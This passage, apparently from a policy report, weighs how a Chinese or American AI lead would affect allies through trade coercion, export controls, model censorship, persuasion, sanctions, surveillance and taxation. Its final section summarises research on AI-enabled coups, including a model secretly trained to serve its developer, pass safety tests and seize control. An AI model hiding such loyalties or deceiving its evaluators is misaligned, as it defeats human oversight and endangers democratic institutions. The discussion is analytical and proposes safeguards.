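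The Dutch dispute is less one-sided, because the Netherlands acted first. In September 2025, citing national security, it took control of Nexperia, a maker of simple car chips owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Beijing lifted the block after Trump met Xi in late October, and that the Dutch government gave up control in November as a "show of goodwill". The company has remained split. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze about $318 million of its assets until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. That November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China. Wingtech refuses to accept the order, for reasons given in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal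 Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Chinese coercion has mostly failed to make governments reverse the decisions that angered Beijing. But the table includes only governments that went ahead despite the risk, so it misses any that were deterred. If another European country considered naming an office "Taiwanese" and settled for "Taipei" because of the pressure on Lithuania, that pressure worked without anyone outside the government knowing.

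Three things seem to have limited the damage. China avoided hurting itself, for example by never blocking the Australian iron ore its steel mills needed. Targets found other buyers or suppliers. Beijing was also wary of the United States. The Straits Times judges that the curbs on Japan were meant to hurt without provoking American pushback. A Chinese lead in AI could weaken all three limits.

### What an AI lead would add

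China would lose little by withholding a hosted AI service. Blocking Australian iron ore would have closed Chinese steel mills, but cutting off Australian users of an AI model would cost a Chinese company some subscriptions and free its processors for other customers. If the Chinese model were well ahead of the others, Australia would have no equally good supplier to turn to. The pressure would therefore resemble China's rare-earth controls more than its tariffs on Australian wine.

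The military consequences would be greatest around Taiwan. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force, and its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Better AI could help Chinese forces find American and Japanese ships in satellite and sonar data, control drones that jamming has cut off from their operators, and search for weaknesses in Taiwan's ports and power grid. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic thinks a new capability could reach the field in weeks. That seems fast for any army, but Graylin, who disagrees with Anthropic about most of the contest, also believes that Chinese agencies adopt models far faster than the American military does.

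Even with better AI, China would still have to move an army across 130 kilometres of sea to invade Taiwan, which would have American models to help defend it. The effect of a Chinese lead would depend on its size and on whether China also had the ships and missiles to exploit it.

Taiwan's chip factories would be of limited use to an invader, since they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and foreign maintenance. But China could deprive allies of chips with a blockade alone. At present a blockade would also hurt Chinese companies that depend on Taiwanese chips. If China had gained its AI lead with chips made at home, a blockade would hurt it less, and it would have less reason for caution. In the RAND study's war scenario, though, China attacks because it fears falling behind permanently, a fear it would not have if it were ahead.

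**Cyberattacks** would reach allies far from Taiwan. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack, the Communist Party would have had that capability first. Chinese rules make this more plausible, because since 2021 they have required technology suppliers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. American agencies also keep some flaws secret, but Project Glasswing at least gave software makers a chance to repair theirs before the capability spread.

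China's strength in robots could give it another kind of influence. Manufacturers often send software to modern machines over a network, and they can use the same connection to tell a machine to stop. In 2025 Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested a Chinese electric bus and found that the manufacturer could remotely access the bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics. Ruter found no misuse but concluded that the manufacturer could in theory disable the bus. A factory can disconnect its robots, but it then loses the improvements that made Chinese AI worth buying. Japan has large robot makers of its own, while Germany's best-known robot maker, KUKA, has belonged to the Chinese company Midea since 2017.

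### The case for accepting a Chinese lead

China seems to treat allies much better with its AI models than with its minerals, having given away many of its best models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, released in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a Japanese government programme, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Another state-funded Japanese model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

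Rakuten released its model while China was sending Japan no dysprosium. The dispute over Taiwan didn't affect the copy of DeepSeek V3 already downloaded in Japan. Downloaded weights don't run out, so their users don't need new supplies from China as a magnet factory needs more dysprosium. An ally that relied on such models would be less vulnerable to Beijing than Gennai's users are to Washington.

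Supporters of this view can add that China wants other countries to have a say. In July 2026 Beijing founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement promises beneficial, safe and fair AI that serves all humanity, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, aimed at developing countries.

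WAICO has 29 founding members. Those named in the two reports include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but not Japan, South Korea, Australia or any NATO member. Free models and training are a real benefit to a country that Washington has largely ignored. An ally should judge WAICO as it judges Pax Silica, by whether the leading power has accepted any limit on itself. WAICO's published aims contain no such limit. They don't commit China to keep releasing models or to keep AI out of its trade disputes. Homeland Security Newswire also notes that an institution able to distribute a resource can ration it.

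Some scholars argue that China's ambitions are limited. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude from official Chinese texts that China's leaders care mainly about stability at home, borders and a few long-standing claims such as Taiwan, and do not want to replace the United States as the world's dominant power. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, instead finds in Chinese documents a strategy to displace American order, first in Asia and then globally.

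If Kang and his colleagues are right, Portugal and Canada have much less to fear from a Chinese lead than Doshi's account implies. Japan, South Korea and Australia would be less reassured, since they are in the region concerned. Distance does not give complete protection, because a government with narrow aims can still pursue them wherever someone gets in the way. China punished Lithuania, about 6,000 kilometres from Beijing, over the word "Taiwanese" in the name of a representative office.

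### Would a leading China still publish its models?

The case for accepting a Chinese lead depends heavily on open weights, and Chinese companies began publishing them when they were behind. A company that is behind has good reasons to publish its weights. Foreign developers trust a model more readily if they can inspect it and run it themselves, and they improve it at no cost to the company that made it. Free models also make it harder for the leader to charge for its own. Yoon made this argument in March 2025 in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, and warned that the openness might not last because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would eventually want to protect their technology and earn money from it.

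A Chinese developer in the lead would have less reason to publish its best model than one that was behind, because it would have less need to win trust and would give its advantage to American competitors. Singer and Sheehan's cycle suggests that the state would tighten control at about the same time.

There are already signs that China's best models are becoming less open. In 2026 Alibaba kept its best model private for the first time, apparently for commercial reasons. Then Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, another leading developer, to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautions that this was not conclusive and that the limits might apply only to future releases.

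On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three thresholds, any of which would trigger the licence requirement: training with at least 10^26 computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

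The thresholds are set around the level of China's most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by late October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test could apply to many more, because it includes measures as different as safety and volume of use and doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

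The draft exempts technology that is already public, so DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K3 would stay free. It is less clear how the rules would treat a model that is about to be released. The ministry has offered "automatic authorization" for open-source technology and told the South China Morning Post that clearance would be immediate on filing. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks the practical meaning of this is still unclear. Even if licences were automatic at first, officials could later start refusing them. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, though the final rules had not appeared by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still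 described them as proposed.

The treatment of hosted services may matter more to allies. Under the ministry's explanation, foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet, but a company that installed the model on computers abroad would be exporting it. Beijing would therefore require a license only for the kind of access that it cannot cut off. That would be a problem for an ally looking for a fallback, even if Beijing did not intend it. The stated purpose of the restrictions is to prevent misuse, including attacks on infrastructure, and American restrictions on Mythos have a similar purpose.

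Some companies have adapted before the rules are final. The journalists Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the ability of new models to carry out cyberattacks. These changes partly help allies, because criminals also use open models. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But the Chinese state could presumably keep the stronger versions.

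ChinaTalk also reads the draft as claiming wider jurisdiction. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. Under the draft rules, a similar sale would need an export licence, and companies that moved abroad would still be subject to the rules. American chip controls already reach companies in allied countries in a similar way.

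None of this means that Beijing has ended open release, though Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that it could. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, Xi has continued to praise open source, and closing all models would embarrass China in front of the countries it has just recruited to WAICO. Dozens of Chinese developers also compete for users, and the weaker ones would still have the same reasons to publish as any developer that is behind.

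If China led, its older and smaller models would most likely remain free to download, while its best ones would become hosted services. An ally could still use its downloaded copies for translation or office work. For cyberdefence, where even a short lag can matter, it would need the hosted models and would depend on Beijing much as it now depends on Washington.

### How the American alliance raises the cost

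Neutral countries would also face a stronger China, but they would have fewer quarrels with it than American allies would. South Korea's dispute with China began over an American missile-defence system. In defending her remark, Takaichi said that abandoning American forces in a conflict could undermine the alliance. The Netherlands restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China partly because Washington asked it to. Indonesia has no comparable obligations, so Beijing has fewer reasons to punish it and more reason to win it over with cheap AI.

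A war over Taiwan would also draw in allies, but neutral countries could hope to stay out of it. Japan hosts the American bases closest to the island, which Chinese planners have to treat as possible targets. If an AI lead made Chinese missiles more accurate or Chinese hackers more effective, people near Okinawa's airfields would be in more danger, while people in Jakarta would mostly suffer from disrupted trade.

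A Chinese lead would also make American military help less certain. Allies have planned their forces on the assumption that this help would arrive and be effective, and Japan or Australia would need many years to replace it. Neutral countries, which never had an American security guarantee, might even gain from a Chinese lead for a time if both powers offered them better terms.

But neutrality is not always safer. Mongolia has no alliance with the United States and sells most of its exports to China. When it received the Dalai Lama in 2016, China postponed loan talks and put new fees on Mongolian goods, and within weeks Mongolia's foreign minister said his government would not invite the Dalai Lama again. Japan has resisted Chinese pressure for more than a year. It is far richer than Mongolia, but its alliance with the United States probably helps too, if The Straits Times is right that Beijing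 has tried to avoid an American reaction.

That protection has not extended to the minerals themselves. Washington negotiated a truce under which Beijing suspended many of its export controls. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that China has since prolonged its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States until 27 January 2027. Hindustan Times notes that the separate restrictions on Japan remain in force. Tokyo has asked Washington to help persuade China to ease them. If China led in AI as well as in minerals, the United States would have less to offer Beijing in exchange for easing those restrictions and would need more concessions for itself.

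## How each lead would act on allied political systems

Chip rules and mineral bans put pressure on allied governments from outside. A country that leads in AI might also influence an ally's politics from within, by affecting what its citizens read, what laws its parliament passes, whether its judges and researchers can work freely, and how much tax it collects. It is fairly easy to show that a foreign power could do these things. But they would affect democracy only if they changed a vote, a law, a ruling or a piece of research, which is much harder to show.

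### What the models say

Chinese regulations require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, though the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions.

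A high refusal rate could also mean that a model is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated the two explanations by testing ten models with requests that were identical except for the country. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The researchers also varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped to organise people, and found more refusals for organising, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among China's censors, who tolerate some criticism but suppress whatever could bring a crowd together.

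In an allied country, a Chinese model's restrictions fall mainly on discussion of China. The model would probably help a tenants' group in Ottawa with a protest about rent, but it would be more likely to refuse a Uyghur group in the same city that wanted help with a protest about China. If China led in AI, however, relations with China would be among the subjects Canadians most needed to discuss freely.

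American models also refuse political questions, and how often they refuse depends on the language. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested 14 models with questions about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Claude and GPT refused more often when the question was in Chinese, while DeepSeek, Qwen and the French Mistral refused more often in Arabic. Gemini's consumer version refused often overall because of its safety filters. The count included some answers in which a model said it did not know the person, so not every refusal was censorship.

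A model's answers can also change with the language of the question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 expressed different cultural values in English and Chinese. A Japanese ministry therefore can't rely on tests that others ran in English.

The slant researchers have measured in American models mostly follows American party lines. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standards for ideological neutrality. The order doesn't cover foreign customers, but it may still affect the models they get if a company trains one model for everyone.

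A company can change what its chatbot says very quickly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. If one employee could do this, by accident or on purpose, a government that controlled the company could do it more subtly.

Chatbots can also distort an election without anyone intending it. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot as voting advisers, using invented voter profiles. In more than half the cases, the chatbots recommended one of the same two parties, one far-right and one left-wing. They seldom recommended some other parties, even to voters whose views matched those parties' positions. American intentions are a poor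 explanation for this pattern, since one of the four chatbots was French.

All these tests measured what models said rather than what people believed or did afterwards, so they show only a capacity to influence politics. How well an ally can protect itself depends partly on whether it holds the weights. Liu and colleagues found the extra refusals about China even in open-weight models, so a ministry that builds on one may adopt those refusals without noticing. But it can also retrain the model to remove them, a remedy that users of a hosted model, American or Chinese, don't have. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer the questions the original avoided.

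### Persuasion

A model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is easy to notice, but a model that argues well for a policy may be harder to resist. The best evidence on this comes from an allied country. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, most of them on British policy issues, with 6,923 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

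The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Further coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI, did not significantly improve their results. Among people who had opposed the position beforehand, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

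The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people were almost completely unable to tell which partners had given them false information.

A foreign state that wanted to use this would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. The participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a foreign state drew one voter in ten into a conversation like this, average opinion across the electorate would move by 1.3 points on the 100-point scale at once, and about 0.2 points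 of that shift would remain after several months. This might matter in a close referendum if the conversations took place in the last week, but it would matter less if the other side had an equally good chatbot.

A state also probably does not need to lead in AI to do this. All the models in the study were American, but *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, found that special training and good prompts increased a model's persuasiveness more than greater size did. A Chinese or Russian campaign in Canada could use a model months behind the frontier. An American lead would not prevent such a campaign, though better American tools might help Canada detect it.

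A country that leads in AI gains an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots, so a supplier doesn't have to lure anyone into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could also influence a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If both parties in a Belgian election bought campaign tools from the same foreign company, and its model argued more fluently for one of them, that party would have an advantage even though both had equal access to the tools.

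So far, reaching a large audience has not reliably won votes. Musk used X, which he owns, to promote the far-right party AfD before Germany's February 2025 election. The party won 20.8 percent of the vote, close to its polling before he began. A Canadian public inquiry found that China was the most active foreign power interfering in the country's politics, but that foreign interference had not changed which party won the 2019 and 2021 elections, though the inquiry could not rule out an effect in a few constituencies. Neither case involved persuasive chatbots, so they are weak evidence about future campaigns. There is strong evidence that AI can change opinions in a conversation, but none so far that a foreign state has used it to change the result of an election.

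### Pressure on laws and on speech

Washington can also openly put pressure on an ally's politics. The main dispute is over the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to act on reports of illegal content, assess risks such as election manipulation, and let researchers study their data. The Trump administration calls the law censorship, and Vice President Vance has also attacked the EU's AI Act as excessive regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. This threat explicitly linked chips to an ally's laws, which the shutdown of June 2026 did not.

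On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who had championed the law as a European commissioner. The other four, two from Britain and two from Germany, ran groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation. A visa ban is a mild punishment, but the five had either drafted a law through the normal legislative process or argued publicly for its use. Anyone who takes a similar job in future has to consider that they might be barred too.

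The National Security Strategy, published in the same month, warns of "civilizational erasure" in Europe, welcomes the growing influence of "patriotic European parties" and lists "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations" among its aims. American presidents had taken sides in allied politics before. In 2016 Barack Obama told British voters that leaving the EU would put their country at "the back of the queue" for a trade deal. He was advising voters on one decision, whereas the strategy describes a continuing effort to change allies' direction.

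The United States has a legitimate interest in the Digital Services Act because American companies have to obey it. Some European civil libertarians share the American concern that the act encourages platforms to delete lawful speech, and Europeans who oppose their governments' policies may welcome foreign support. These points justify argument and negotiation, but not punishing individuals for their part in another democracy's legislation.

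The pressure did not stop the Commission at first. In January 2026, a month after the visa bans, it opened an investigation into Grok's sexualised images of real people. The pressure's effect on the AI Act is less clear. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Washington must have welcomed this, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a delay themselves, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much American pressure contributed.

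Beijing's pressure usually targets what people say about China. In early 2025 Sheffield Hallam University in England told one of its professors, Laura Murphy, to stop her research on forced labour in China. Documents she obtained showed that Chinese security officers had questioned a university employee in China, and that China had blocked the university's websites, which made it harder to recruit students there. The university said it had also been unable to insure the work. It apologised in October 2025 and let her continue.

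The effect was temporary, but research that would have informed British debate stopped for months, at least partly because of a foreign government. The Hong Kong authorities have also offered rewards of a million Hong Kong dollars (about US$128,000) for information leading to the arrest of activists who live in Britain, Canada and Australia. Some of these activists are citizens of allied countries, and they did nothing illegal where they live.

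AI had little to do with these cases. Sheffield Hallam depended on Chinese students, and the visa bans required only control of a border. A lead in AI would give either country another way to apply pressure, because it could withhold its best models. A British laboratory that relied on a Chinese company's best model for its chemistry might quietly ask sociologists at the same university to avoid research that could offend Beijing.

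### Courts and other institutions

The clearest example of American reach into an institution that allies support involves the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and genocide. Its 125 member states include every EU country, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not the United States. The court has issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and has investigated Americans over Afghanistan. The US government objects that it never accepted the court's jurisdiction, and many Americans in both parties have long shared that view.

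In February 2025 Trump signed an order that allowed sanctions on people who work for the International Criminal Court, beginning with its prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* says that Khan lost the account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never ended or suspended its services to the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while someone disconnected the account. It is still unclear who did what, and Khan could have lost his account while Microsoft kept serving the court. The case therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft cut off the court, and people who cite it as a demonstrated "kill switch" claim too much.

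The effects on individual judges are much better documented. Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026) reports that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. The cards came from the Netherlands and Canada, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Companies in her home country and in the country where she worked thus applied sanctions that neither country supported. By August 2026 Washington had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, including its president, Tomoko Akane, who is Japanese.

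On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the International Criminal Court itself. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain objected in a joint statement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told allies to join the American campaign and said the United States would otherwise dismantle the court "piece by piece", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

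The sanctions have not yet taken full effect. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that a broad licence lets companies keep dealing with the court until 7 April 2027 and covers salaries, rent and the member states' contributions. The State Department may adjust that period depending on whether member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Here Washington is openly using access as leverage over countries that include its allies.

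Washington has treated software differently. A separate licence with no stated end date allows telecommunications, office software, cybersecurity and cloud storage, though not for the judges and prosecutors who are under sanctions themselves. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University, quoted by Cybernews, reads this as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's "digital sovereignty" movement. If he is right, the risk of losing customers has restrained Washington. That restraint would be weaker if American AI were so far ahead that European customers had no alternative.

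The court has already reduced its exposure by moving its office computers from Microsoft software to open-source alternatives and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC*. Its AI-based systems may be harder to replace. The prosecutor's office stores and analyses evidence with American cloud services, and its portal for new submissions uses machine learning to sort them.

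Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to activate the EU's Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists, before the broad licence expires. The Dutch foreign minister has called this the "nuclear option". The EU used the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the American market more than they feared breaking EU law. A bank in Frankfurt would face the same choice over serving the International Criminal Court. To avoid this problem, Amnesty International and another rights group have proposed giving the court an account at the European Central Bank, as Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump* reports.

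American sanctions have affected the people who run the International Criminal Court, which allied parliaments chose to join. There is no public evidence that any judge has ruled differently because of them. The prosecutor's office slowed down in the first months, but its investigations continued. The sanctions get their power mostly from the dollar and the American banking system, and AI would extend that power to more of an institution's daily work. Opponents can at least challenge the sanctions in American courts. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) reports that the organisation and three others sued in August.

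China has tried something similar with much less success. In March 2021, after the EU imposed sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs, Beijing sanctioned several members of the European Parliament, the parliament's human rights subcommittee and the German research institute MERICS. The politicians could no longer visit China, but they kept their bank cards and email because the providers weren't Chinese. The parliament responded by freezing an investment agreement that Beijing wanted. If China led in AI and European institutions ran on its hosted services, Chinese sanctions would do far more damage, and the people sanctioned would be unlikely to get help from a Chinese court.

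### Surveillance tools

The main worry about Chinese AI abroad has been that it helps governments watch their own citizens. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2025) collected data on the worldwide trade in surveillance AI and compared the buyers' political systems. They found that China exports substantially more of this technology than other countries do, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it, especially from China and especially after unrest at home.

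The version from the National Bureau of Economic Research reports no such pattern in these countries' imports of other advanced technologies from China or of AI from the United States. The link is specific to Chinese surveillance AI, which makes it harder to attribute to countries buying more of everything from China or more AI from everyone.

Governments' purchases of cameras after unrest also coincided with a wider decline in their countries' political institutions. This is the closest thing in this area to evidence of an effect on democracy, but it doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline. A government that has decided to suppress protests may buy cameras, arrest journalists and replace judges in the same year, and it might make the arrests and replace the judges even without the cameras. The researchers say only that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state.

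The finding has limited relevance to Japan, Canada or Germany, which are not weak democracies. Several allies have been removing Chinese equipment. In November 2022 the British government told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if they came from companies subject to China's intelligence law, and Australia began removing such cameras from official buildings in 2023. These governments were mainly worried about spying by Beijing rather than misuse of the cameras by their own police.

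American suppliers are more important to the police forces of these countries. Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police could identify faces, and the Canadian federal police were among its customers. In 2021 Canada's privacy commissioners found this to be illegal mass surveillance, and by then the company had left the country. Some German states use software from the American company Palantir to combine police records. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down two states' rules for such analysis because they gave the police too much freedom. In both countries domestic institutions limited the use of these tools, and the American government did not punish either country for it.

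If an ally's own government wants to abuse surveillance, it may matter little which country supplies the tools. Investigators found that Krzysztof Brejza's phone had been hacked with Pegasus, spyware from an Israeli company, in 2019, when he was running the Polish opposition's campaign. In 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Neither the American nor the Chinese government made these decisions. A lead in AI by either country would make such tools better and cheaper, and an ally with weak courts would be at risk whichever country sold them.

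### Public finance

The last kind of influence can arise without anyone intending it. Democracies pay for schools, pensions and armies largely by taxing work and profits inside their borders. If AI replaces some of that work and the profits go to companies abroad, a government has less money to spend and less bargaining power.

In an invented example, an insurance company in an allied country employs 100 clerks for €5 million a year, and the state collects 35 percent of that, or €1.75 million, in taxes and social contributions. The company then replaces the clerks with a foreign AI service. The tax the state loses depends on the price of the service and on whether the clerks find other work. The table assumes a profit tax of 25 percent and a supplier that pays no tax in the allied country.

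| | Service costs €1 million | Service costs €4.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the insurer's profit | €4 million | €0.5 million |
| Extra profit tax | €1 million | €0.125 million |
| Change in revenue if no clerk finds work | −€0.75 million | −€1.625 million |
| Change in revenue if half find equally paid work | +€0.125 million | −€0.75 million |

The price depends on competition. If several suppliers offer equally good models, they undercut each other, and most of the gain stays with the insurer or its customers, where the ally can tax it. If one country's companies are far ahead, they can charge almost as much as the clerks cost. A large lead could therefore harm an ally's finances even if the leading country were entirely friendly. The example illustrates how this could happen but is not a forecast, because it leaves out other gains such as lower insurance premiums and new kinds of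 jobs.

The supplier pays so little because most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there. Governments negotiated for years over a plan to let customers' countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits, until Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. Some allies had meanwhile introduced digital services taxes, which apply to a company's local revenue even if it has no office there.

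Canada's parliament passed a 3 percent digital services tax in 2024. It would have fallen mostly on American companies, and the parliamentary budget office expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Canada dropped it two days later, and the talks resumed. In October he broke them off again, this time over a television advertisement.

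This is the clearest case here of an ally changing a law under American pressure. The United States used access to its market as leverage, not access to AI, and some economists thought it was a bad tax anyway. Britain kept a similar 2 percent tax in its own trade deal of May 2025, so an ally doesn't always have to yield. But a country that wanted to tax AI services in the same way would face the same objection from Washington, and it might also have to worry about losing access to those services.

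A few countries gain from the present tax rules. Ireland, for example, collects a large share of its corporation tax from a handful of American companies that book profits there. Its budget benefits from an American lead but also depends on decisions by those companies and the US Congress.

A Chinese lead would affect public finances differently. An insurer that downloaded an open-weight Chinese model would pay no licence fee, and much of what it spent on running the model could go to local data centres and engineers, whom the ally can tax. That advantage would shrink if Chinese companies kept their best models for hosted services. The larger loss would probably come through industry, where China is strongest. If Chinese carmakers used AI and robots to undersell Audi, Ingolstadt, where Audi has its headquarters, would lose both wages and business tax, and the federal government would have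 to fund unemployment benefits from a smaller economy.

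## Whether the leading country would stay as it is

An ally that backs the leading country also backs that country's future governments. An American lead could last through several presidencies, and a Chinese lead could outlast Xi Jinping, who is 73. AI makes those future governments harder to predict because it could weaken one of the oldest limits on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation.

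South Korea showed how reluctant soldiers can limit a leader's power. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked their way, many soldiers moved slowly, and the members who got inside voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed drones would have carried out the same orders fully unless someone had designed them to refuse.

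Officials and workers also limit what a ruler can do. An official can delay an illegal order or leak it. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI did most of their work, a ruler could lose nearly everyone's support and still have a functioning army, tax office and economy.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

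In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. The systems they have in mind would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack.

The most visible way to seize power is for a president or general to openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Each step can pass for modernisation. He wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because a few battalions were enough in some past coups when the other units stood aside.

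A less visible route is secret loyalty, in which the head of an AI company has a model trained to serve him while appearing to serve its users. The model passes its safety tests, the army and the ministries install it, and it acts for him once it has enough control. If the company uses its models to build their successors, the loyalty could spread to later models without anyone adding it again.

The remaining route is exclusive access. For some months, a few people in a company or government may have far better AI systems than anyone else. They could use these systems to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign that opponents could not match. Even without a military coup, an elected leader with such an advantage could gradually weaken courts, rivals and the press until elections no longer threatened him.

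Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for each route. They say companies should train models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the company's own executives ask, and let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. Companies should also share their strongest systems with several groups, so that nobody has exclusive access. Governments should require military AI to obey the law, make sure no single official can direct enough of it to seize power, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

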